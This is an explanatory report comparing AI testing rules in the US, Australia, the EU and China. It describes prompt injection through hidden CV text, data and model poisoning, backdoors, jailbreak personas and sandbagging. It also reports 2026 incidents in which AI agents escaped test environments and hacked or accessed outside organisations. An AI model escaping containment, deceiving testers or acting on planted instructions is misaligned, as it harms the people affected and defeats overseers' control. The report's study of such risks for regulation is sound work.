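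The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) then ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days of 5 June, followed by annual reviews. The deadline was 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version. The memorandum called for rapid access to the most advanced models and for rigorous testing. It also gave defence and intelligence leaders 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI, which could fill one of the directive's main gaps. It required publication only "where appropriate", so some of these methods may remain secret.

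Congress has moved more slowly. The defence act for fiscal 2026 includes a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models, which the Institute for Law & AI lists among the act's notable provisions. The act also bars the department from using AI from DeepSeek or from countries including China and Russia, with case-by-case waivers. This rule excludes a model because of its origin, regardless of its test results. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* nevertheless found that Congress had not legislated on the reliability of the department's AI models.

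In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft bill for fiscal 2027 that would write the review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it on its own. The draft sets criteria for testing and would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are useful because they happen more often than disasters and can reveal a weakness earlier. The test office would have to ensure that weapons work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments", but that phrase, taken from the directive, sets no numerical standard. The bill had not become law by early December.

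A draft from the House Armed Services Committee also included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for deploying models rapidly.

### How fast to field autonomous weapons

Supporters of faster fielding point out that most drones need a constant radio link to an operator, which an enemy can jam. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine and that Russia has come closest to full autonomy. Russia learns from every engagement, and CSIS argues that the United States cannot match this by deliberating. A 2018 US government paper, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, adds the humanitarian argument that automated targeting can strike more accurately and harm fewer civilians. If so, delay could also lead to more deaths.

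In September 2026, Hegseth announced a new Pentagon command for autonomous warfare because the acquisition system was not keeping pace with technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). A Pentagon memo in the autumn was meant to speed up the approval of weapons against drones.

In a June 2026 letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that fielding weapons too quickly could lead to friendly fire and let enemies manipulate the weapons. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm during development and testing. A flaw in an autonomous weapon is particularly dangerous because every copy shares it. If a painted pattern makes one tank-hunting drone attack an ambulance, the same pattern will probably work on the thousands of others with the same software.

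The humanitarian argument also depends on tests, since only a weapon that works as intended will spare civilians. CSIS wants the military to experiment with autonomy in training and exercises, which do not count as fielding under the directive, and to evaluate systematically where the systems fail. It does not ask for fewer tests. The evidence from Ukraine therefore supports quick approvals and early trials more than it supports skipping tests.

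CSIS would extend the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon to the software that assigns targets to many drones at once. A drone could pass all its own tests and still attack the wrong people if that software sent it to the wrong village.

The United States has also sought international commitments through the State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* from November 2023, which 58 states had endorsed a year later. These states agree that military AI should be tested appropriately and rigorously for safety, security and effectiveness, within well-defined uses and throughout its life. For systems that keep learning, they should make sure that critical safety features do not degrade. These commitments resemble parts of Directive 3000.09, but they are not legally binding and set no testing threshold, so two states could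 endorse them and test to very different standards.

### Two rules for public services

Civilian agencies' AI can do serious harm, for example by wrongly denying someone a benefit. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memo M-25-21, which requires US agencies to test *high-impact AI* before they deploy it. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The rule covers the government's own use of AI and is separate from the federal tests of private frontier models.

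An agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements of M-25-21, including the required test. The memo is looser in this respect than Directive 3000.09, whose waiver covers only the senior reviews. NSPM-11 calls for rules on AI in national security systems that are as consistent as appropriate with requirements such as those in M-25-21. If those rules also included the waiver, military and intelligence agencies could waive testing, which the directive does not allow for weapons.

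The Australian government's technical standard for AI gives more detail on how to test. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 26*, agencies must keep formal test data separate from development data and give testers a degree of independence from developers. They must also define what counts as passing a test. For systems whose answers vary, this can mean repeating a test many times and setting a threshold. If nobody can specify the right output, an agency can compare the AI with the system or manual process it replaces.

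Agencies are advised, but not required, to define how they measure *test coverage*, meaning how much of the system the tests exercise, and to match the tests to requirements and risks. The agency recognises that full coverage may be impossible. A benefit form with ten questions and four possible answers to each can be filled in 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, ways. In one kind of *combinatorial testing*, testers choose a few dozen completed forms that together include every pair of answers to two different questions. This finds faults that depend on one or two answers but can miss a fault that occurs only when three particular answers are combined.

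### Metamorphic testing

The Australian standard also tells agencies to consider *metamorphic testing* for generative AI and other systems with no single correct output. Testers change the input in a known way and check whether the output changes as it should.

Suppose an agency uses a language model to summarise letters from people applying for help with rent. One applicant writes about losing a job on 3 March, having two children and owing $1,200. Many different summaries of this letter would be good, so the tester cannot check the model's summary against a fixed text. The tester instead rewords the letter, keeping the facts the same, and asks the model for a second summary. Both summaries should give the same date, number of children and debt. If one mentions two children and the other three, at least one is wrong.

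The tester can also change only the debt, to $2,100. The new summary should show the new amount and keep the other facts. A program can generate and compare thousands of such pairs with little effort, and the tester can combine this method with the 3/*n* rule. If 300 randomly chosen letters produce no contradictions, the contradiction rate for similar letters and rewrites is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

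Consistent answers can still be wrong. If the model leaves the children out of both summaries, the pair passes, even though a caseworker who relies on either one may give the family too little. The agency therefore also needs people to compare a sample of summaries with the original letters.

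## The European Union: testing as a condition of sale

Unlike US agencies, which can waive some of their own tests, companies that sell certain kinds of AI in the European Union will not be able to waive theirs once the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies in full. The Act requires testing for two groups of products. *High-risk systems* include AI that keeps regulated products such as medical devices safe, and AI for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. *General-purpose models with systemic risk* are, roughly, the frontier models.

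The *provider* is the company that develops a product and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider of a high-risk system must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The provider of a frontier model must also evaluate it, but does not need anyone's approval to release it. The Act does not cover military AI, and aviation has its own rules.

### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

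Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
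| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay happened mainly because many national authorities and the *harmonised standards* were not ready. These standards are meant to turn phrases such as "an appropriate level of robustness" into something an engineer can test. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers. In 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, with an original deadline of spring 2025. The first draft, on quality management, did not go out for public comment until October 2025, and the Omnibus still described the standards as delayed in July 2026.

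The Commission had proposed making the new dates depend on whether the standards were ready, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The final law sets fixed dates instead, so the rules will apply in December 2027 even if the standards are late again.

Products already on sale by then are exempt from the high-risk requirements until the company significantly changes their design. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027, for example, would be exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline, although software that changes often will not keep it for long.

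### A hiring tool, from first test to sale

Suppose a company sells software that uses a language model to read job applications and rank the applicants. The Act lists tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. It exempts some systems that play a minor role, such as performing a narrow clerical task, but not systems that profile people, as this one does.

Under Article 9, the company must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. For example, the tool might reject suitable women more often than suitable men, or an employer might let it make decisions that a recruiter should make. The company must then reduce these risks and, before selling the tool, test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds".

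Setting the metrics beforehand stops the company from choosing whichever measure happens to look good. If a bad tool has a 5% chance of passing any one measure by luck, and the company tries 20 independent measures, the chance that it passes at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Suppose the company decides in advance that the tool may wrongly reject at most 5% of suitable applicants, both overall and among people over 55. In a test with 1,000 suitable applicants, it rejects 30, or 3%. With 95% confidence, the true rate lies between 2.0% and 4.3%, so the tool passes overall. But only 100 of the applicants were over 55, and the tool rejected six of them. The true rate for this group could be from about 2% to 13%. Because that range includes 5%, the result is inconclusive, and the company needs to test more applications from older people.

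The Act does not state whether 5% is acceptable, or how confident the company must be that the tool meets the threshold. The thresholds only have to be appropriate to the tool's purpose. Article 9 resembles the Pentagon's weapons directive in this respect. But the company must at least declare the tool's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use, where an employer can compare them with those of a competing tool.

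### The attacks in Article 15

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Robustness concerns errors and faults, such as a CV with an unusual layout that the tool misreads. Cybersecurity concerns people who try to manipulate the system. The Commission's online guide to the Act, European Commission's *Article 15*, stresses that the technical solutions should suit the system's risks and context. The article lists five kinds of attack or weakness, which could affect the hiring tool as follows:

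| In Article 15 | Example for the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone adds invented records of successful employees from one university to the training data |
| Model poisoning | The company builds on a downloaded language model that contains a backdoor |
| Adversarial examples, or model evasion | An applicant hides an instruction in white text on a white page, telling the model to rank the CV first |
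| Confidentiality attacks | Someone extracts details of earlier applicants from the model |
| Model flaws | The model gives extra weight to any CV that repeats the words of the job advertisement |

The first four correspond closely to the poisoning, evasion and privacy attacks in NIST's taxonomy. The Act does not define the fifth, "model flaws". Providers must take measures against all five "where appropriate", but the article does not set a maximum success rate for attacks or specify how hard testers must try. A company could therefore test the hiring tool only with well-known hidden instructions, although CAISI's hijacking tests showed that newly designed attacks can work much better.

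*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) compares the Act with machine-learning research and identifies shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55, which covers frontier models. Differences in vocabulary add to the uncertainty. Machine-learning researchers often use "robustness" for resistance to both attacks and natural changes, whereas the Act places attacks under cybersecurity. An engineer would call a certificate from randomized smoothing evidence of robustness, but under Article 15 it would mainly be evidence of cybersecurity.

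### Who checks the results

The provider of the hiring tool checks its own compliance, and no outsider has to repeat its tests or read the reports. The provider compares its quality management and technical documentation, which includes test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, with the requirements. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. This procedure is a form of *conformity assessment*, the process of showing that a product meets legal requirements before sale.

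Other products need a *notified body*, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to assess them.

| Product | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit-scoring or exam-marking system | The provider |
| Biometric system, such as remote face recognition, that follows harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric system without such standards | A notified body |
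| AI safety component in a medical device | Whoever the law on medical devices requires, often a notified body |
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | The provider evaluates it, and nobody has to approve it |

Because the harmonised standards are late, every provider of a biometric system will need a notified body to check the system until those standards or substitute specifications from the Commission exist. A similar rule applies to regulated products. If product law lets a manufacturer skip the outside body by following standards, the manufacturer may do so only if it has also followed standards covering all the AI requirements.

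A special rule covers AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for it. The AI Office must delegate the work to a notified body, which the provider pays directly.

Self-assessment is quick and cheap, but the same company chooses the threshold, test data and attacks, and then judges the result. The main check comes later, when national authorities can demand the documentation and fine a provider for breaking the rules. They are most likely to investigate after a complaint or an accident. By then, the hiring tool may have rejected thousands of people, and most of them will never learn why.

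A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If the hiring tool keeps learning after its sale, the company does not need a new assessment for changes that it planned and documented in the first one. Replacing the language model inside the tool would probably count as substantial, because the old test results would be weak evidence of how the new model behaves.

### Frontier models under Article 55

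The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach this number in about 12 days at full speed. The European Commission is reviewing the threshold, according to its *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing. This testing can cover both the model's own flaws and its ability to find flaws in other software. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

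The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and completed in July 2025, sets out procedures for meeting these duties. Its chapter on safety and security focuses on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it must use methods such as red teaming and try to bring out the model's full abilities. They must also minimise the chance that a model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging.

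Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, but the Code requires a signatory to have qualified independent evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own testing. A signatory is exempt if the model is at least as safe as a similar model that has already been through the process. It is also exempt if it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

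The second exception is reasonable because few organisations can test a model for help with biological weapons. But companies could come to use it routinely, since one that offers poor access or an unrealistic timetable will find fewer willing evaluators. The Code reduces this problem by requiring signatories to give some independent evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards and to the model's written reasoning. UK AISI had similar access when it tested OpenAI's safeguards.

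### The AI Office begins to ask questions

The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations, require companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Detailed rules on access to models, outside experts and the companies' right to reply followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A panel of independent scientists can also prompt an evaluation if a simple majority of its members votes to send the Commission an alert.

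The AI Office first used its powers on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent formal questions to providers of general-purpose models, and additional questions on Article 55 to those whose models pose systemic risk. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received questions.

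The requests followed two serious incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The Office asked about security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, and about outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

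In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the questions. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month.

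The cases may depend on whether the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market covers the escapes, a question its drafters probably did not have in mind. Lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that it does. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an attack on Hugging Face took place in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as something a provider does deliberately to gather data, and an escape hardly fits that definition.

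The Commission could argue that Article 55 requires a provider to assess the risks of its models and report serious incidents, and that an escape is evidence of how well it has met those duties. That argument is strongest if the model involved, or a closely related one, was already on sale. If the lawyers are right, the testing rules would not cover some of the most dangerous tests. In 2026, agents attacked real organisations during an evaluation at UK AISI, which shows that even experienced testers face this risk.

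### No known exploitable vulnerabilities

The EU also has a general security law for software and connected devices, the Cyber Resilience Act. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must sell their products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" and fix any found later without delay. Since 11 September 2026, they have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting (Better Regulation, *Article 71 Entry into force and application*, 2024). They must send a first warning within 24 hours.

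Authorities treat a high-risk AI system as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act and its declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that Article 15 demands. The Omnibus copied this rule into the AI Act to make it easier to find. The company must still show accuracy and robustness separately. The rule helps only products that both laws cover, and a hiring tool that employers use purely as an online service may fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

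The term "known" works well for ordinary software. Suppose the hiring tool includes a library for opening PDF files, and a researcher discovers that a specially prepared file can take over the computer. The flaw is recorded in public databases. The company compares the record with a list of the components in its product, installs a corrected library, and checks that the file can no longer take over the computer, which anyone else can also check.

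The white text in the CV is different because there is no faulty line of code to replace. The company can block the sentence "rank this applicant first", but the next applicant can write it in Portuguese, spread it across three paragraphs or disguise it as a reference from a former employer. Nobody can list all the versions. Retraining the model may stop many of them, but it may also make new ones work.

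A broad reading of "known" would make it very hard to sell any product based on a language model, because everyone in the field knows that such models have exploitable weaknesses. A narrow reading would cover only specific attacks that somebody has documented. A company could then comply by blocking the published prompts, and it would have less to fix if it tested less. The duties to assess risks and test regularly limit the incentive to test less, but the law does not specify how thoroughly a company must look for vulnerabilities.

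The definition of "exploitable" could allow a product to comply even if its model remains easy to fool. An adversary must be able to use the weakness effectively under practical operating conditions, so the whole product matters as well as the model. The hiring company could remove invisible text before the model reads a CV, keep each applicant's file separate from the others, and have recruiters read a sample of the originals. These safeguards might make the product hard to exploit.

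Someone would still have to decide how much protection is enough. If 2,000 applications a month contain hidden instructions, and the instructions work 0.5% of the time, about ten applicants a month will be wrongly ranked at the top. An employer might accept that if people check the tool's first ranking, but not if the tool invites candidates to interview on its own.

### A baseline for AI security

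ETSI EN 304 223, a standard from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, gives developers more practical instructions. It is based on the British government's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025. ETSI first turned the code into a technical specification and then into a full European standard, which it announced in January 2026.

The British code has 13 principles, and the ETSI standard follows the same structure. They cover five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and the end of a system's life. Some provisions use "shall", which makes them necessary for compliance, and others use "should", which makes them recommendations. For the hiring tool, the main steps would be:

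1. During design, model the threats, including attacks specific to AI such as data poisoning, and decide which risks to accept.
2. During development, record where the data and any ready-made models came from, and protect the model, the data and the prompts from tampering.
3. Before release, test the tool as part of a security assessment. The employer that installs it must then test it too, with the developer's support.
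4. In use, log and monitor the tool's behaviour, supply security updates where possible, and treat a major update like a new model that needs new tests.
5. At the end, dispose of the model and data securely.

The British code only recommends independent security testers, so a developer can follow it without any outside check. But it is clearer than Article 15 about who should do what, because it divides duties among developers, the organisations that run a system and those that control its data. The words "where possible" allow for weaknesses in a model that have no patch. If the developer cannot supply an update, it has to tell others about the problem so they can protect themselves.

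Neither document limits how often attacks may succeed. Following the ETSI standard does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the harmonised standards. A company could still include the ETSI tests in its technical documentation, and they would be better evidence than a test plan it wrote alone.

### What industry objects to

Companies' most effective objection has been that they could not prepare for rules whose details did not exist. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission at first refused, but four months later it proposed the Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk rules by 12 to 16 months. The objection was fair about the standards, but a company did not need a harmonised standard to find out whether its hiring tool rejected older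 applicants. The delay leaves those applicants without the Act's protection for longer.

Manufacturers also complained that they would have to prove the same thing under several laws. The Omnibus addressed much of this complaint. It removed machinery from the products directly covered by the high-risk rules, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery law by August 2028. The Commission can also exempt other products from individual AI requirements if existing law protects people equally well. The effect on safety will depend on how strictly the Commission applies that condition.

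Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Supporters of the Code can reply that it is optional and that Article 55 binds Meta anyway. But the first information requests give Meta's argument some support. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, concludes from them that the AI Office expects companies either to sign the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If so, a company that refuses to sign can choose its own methods but gains little else.

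Some critics think the rules demand too little. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations. They called for the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, for example about computing power and test results. Doing so would take more people than the AI Office has. It employed 140, 40 of them on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare.

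## China: a security assessment before public launch

In China, a company that wants to offer even an ordinary chatbot to the public usually has to let the authorities try it first, whereas a provider in the European Union can release a frontier model without anyone's approval. The legal basis is Article 17 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which requires a security assessment and a filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization".

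### Which services have to file

The Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Universities that build models for research and banks that use them only internally are exempt. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the regulator can call for technical measures against it.

The Measures do not define "public opinion properties". In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and its provincial offices decide which products have them. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that the filing generally covers all chatbots and image generators open to the public, and that officials may also include some products intended only for businesses. The article draws on interviews in spring 2024 with Chinese lawyers who had guided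 companies through the process.

Article 17 refers to older rules for recommendation algorithms, under which a company could file up to ten working days after launch. For generative AI, the authorities added a second, stricter filing without writing it into the Measures. "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later," one lawyer told Bit Wise. For a company with a new homework chatbot, the process would look roughly like this:

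1. The company registers its algorithm under the older rules, which is largely a formality.
2. It tests the model and submits a self-assessment report, the user agreement, its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. It gives the provincial office test accounts, and officials or their contractors question the chatbot.
4. If they are not satisfied, the company adjusts the model and they test it again.
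5. The CAC publishes the filing, and the company displays the model's name and filing number in the product.

If the chatbot simply calls a model that another company has already filed, a local registration is enough.

### The test in the national standard

The company's own test follows a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It builds on *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document usually called TC260-003, from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260. The question banks and pass marks below are the same in both documents.

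The standard lists 31 risks in five categories. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk.

| Category | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 100 |
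| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy | 140 |
| Failings in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130, so the company can choose the topics of the other 870 questions. It also needs a bank of questions the model should refuse and a bank of questions it should answer. It must update all three banks every month.

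| Test | Size of the bank | Number sampled | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers on all 31 risks | at least 2,000 | at least 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | at least 90% free of every risk in each check |
| Questions to refuse | at least 500 | at least 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | at least 500 | at least 300 | at most 5% refused |

A chatbot that refused every question could pass the first two tests but would fail the last. The bank of questions that the chatbot should answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health, so the company cannot block these subjects entirely. But the test counts only refusals, so a chatbot that answered all 300 questions wrongly would still pass.

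The company must also check its training data. People must examine at least 4,000 random items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% of them must be free of prohibited content. Software must examine at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

The "T" in GB/T means the standard is recommended, and the test methods are in an appendix labelled "for reference". But the 90% rule is also in the main text, and *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) describes the standard as a de facto benchmark for filing.

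### What 900 out of 1,000 shows

Suppose the homework chatbot gives acceptable answers to 900 of 1,000 randomly drawn questions, exactly the minimum. With 95% confidence, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019

or 1.9 percentage points either way. The true pass rate on questions like these is therefore between about 88% and 92%. The sample is large enough to catch a bad model, since one with a true rate of 80% would have practically no chance of passing. The test also gives the company a repeatable way to see whether an update has made the model worse.

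The chatbot passes despite 100 recorded failures, which could all concern the same few risks because the pass mark applies only to the total. If 50 of the 2,000 questions are about promoting terrorism, around 25 of them will be in the sample. The chatbot could fail all of these and still score 97.5%.

The 90% refers to the model's raw output. Users may see fewer bad answers than the score suggests, because the company must also screen what they type and suspend those who repeatedly enter prohibited material.

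The test shows little about how a model would withstand attackers. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, notes that it consists of simple questions and answers and does not require red teaming. The company writes the questions, and nobody has to reword one after a refusal or lead the model towards a forbidden answer over several turns. Even without these techniques, a person who asked 20 questions like those in the bank would have a 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88% chance of getting at least one prohibited answer from the raw model.

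Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, measured how much simple jailbreak prompts change the results. They tested 20 models on 2,303 questions in Chinese, most of them from a public test set by Fudan University and a government standards institute, both of which helped draft the standard. Three AI judges voted on each answer. For the jailbreak test, the researchers first told the model to adopt a dangerous persona, then added an instruction not to refuse.

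| Models | Compliant answers, plain question | With persona | With persona and order not to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 97.0% | 98.8% | 90.6% |
| Other | 88.6% | 75.4% | 61.4% |
| Average | 92.8% | 87.1% | 76.0% |

The persona alone seems to have made the Chinese models more cautious. With both additions, their failure rate rose from 3% to 9.4%, which would still satisfy the 90% rule. Both additions were generic, so an attacker who targeted one chatbot could probably cause more failures.

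### Content control and technical security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which makes "security assessment" a misleading translation. All 3,000 questions in the three banks concern the model's output, and every percentage pass mark applies either to its answers or to the content of its training data. The list of 31 risks doesn't include an outsider taking over the system, although an attack that extracted personal data would fall under privacy. It also doesn't explicitly mention helping users with hacking or weapons, which UK AISI tests for, though broad items such as harm to health could cover this.

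Political material carries the most weight in this content test. The eight risks under "socialist core values" include terrorism and pornography, which many countries restrict, but also harm to the "national image". The company's list of blocked keywords must have at least 10,000 entries, with at least 200 for each of these eight risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but it needs none for the other three categories.

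For technical security, GB/T 45654-2025 requires the company to regularly audit its code and the open-source components it uses, check the model for backdoors, monitor inputs for injection and other attacks, and keep the training and operating environments separate. The backdoor check is new since TC260-003. But an assessor verifies most of this by reading documents. For backdoors, the company needs only a technical plan for detecting and handling them, and records showing that it did so. Detectors in the TrojAI programme varied widely in performance on language models, but the standard does not specify a detection method or a minimum success rate, so a company could pass with a weak detector that found nothing.

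Other standards address some of the same issues. Bit Wise mentions one from March 2024 with detailed requirements on resistance to adversarial attacks, and some of those requirements may apply to jailbreaks.

### A registration or a licence

Scholars disagree about how strict the filing is. Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Bit Wise cites, reports that lawyers see many companies merely registering their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that regulators turned registration into something closer to a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. The interviews support Sheehan for models that a company files itself, because officials test them before launch and can keep them offline. Zhang's description fits better for products built on a model already on file.

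Officials often require more than the published standard. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions, rather than the standard's 2,000, and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%, rather than the standard's 95%. The official tests are probably harder than the published one, but the CAC does not disclose them. Everyone interviewed for Bit Wise agreed that the tests focus on content.

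The company's own test is easier to manipulate. Companies may hire an outside assessor, but industry insiders said in 2024 that practically none did. TC260-003 required three senior people to sign an in-house report, which at least made them answerable for it. One anonymous technology worker in Beijing thought companies could still hide prohibited training data from regulators. *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, an overview from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, also says it is unclear how far companies will follow the standards while rushing to develop new models.

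Nobody can calculate a failure rate, because the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes only successful filings and a company that falls short can adjust its model and try again. The number of successful filings has grown quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 446 new filings in 2025 and 748 in total by year-end. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives a total of 1,245 by 31 October 2026, plus 955 registrations of products built on filed models.

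The pace rose from about 37 filings a month in 2025 to 50 in 2026. In Beijing, the average filing time has fallen to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). This could mean companies prepare better or officials test less. In 2024, when the total was only 190, a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was already struggling to keep up.

Updates are a weak point. The standard tells companies to repeat their assessment after "important" changes but does not define "important". ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* explains that the public register lists model families, not individual versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 therefore share one entry, even though R1 was a new kind of model that reasons step by step. An outsider cannot tell from the register whether anyone tested the version now in use.

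The authorities also act after launch. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the first phase of a CAC campaign dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products. That is over six times the number of filed and registered services. Many products may therefore have reached the public without a filing, although the campaign also covered other violations.

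### The rules of 2025 and 2026

TC260-003 told companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy or modify itself, write malware, or help make biological or chemical weapons. It included no test for these risks, and the 2025 standard omits the warning. TC260 and the national computer emergency centre raised similar concerns in September 2025 in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which they published under the CAC's guidance.

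The framework is not binding, but *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes it as a preview of future standards. The framework covers nearly thirty risks, including terrorists' access to knowledge about weapons, loss of human control, and flaws that spread from an open-weight model to everything built on it. It proposes remedies such as keeping sensitive weapons data out of training and adding "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. For open-weight models, it does little more than call for stronger assessment. It also proposes grading systems by level of intelligence, use and scale, which could eventually lead to tougher tests for the most capable models. Ten days after the framework was published, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for this grading.

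Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States would. But they also think China lags behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks, and that control of political content will remain the core of China's binding rules.

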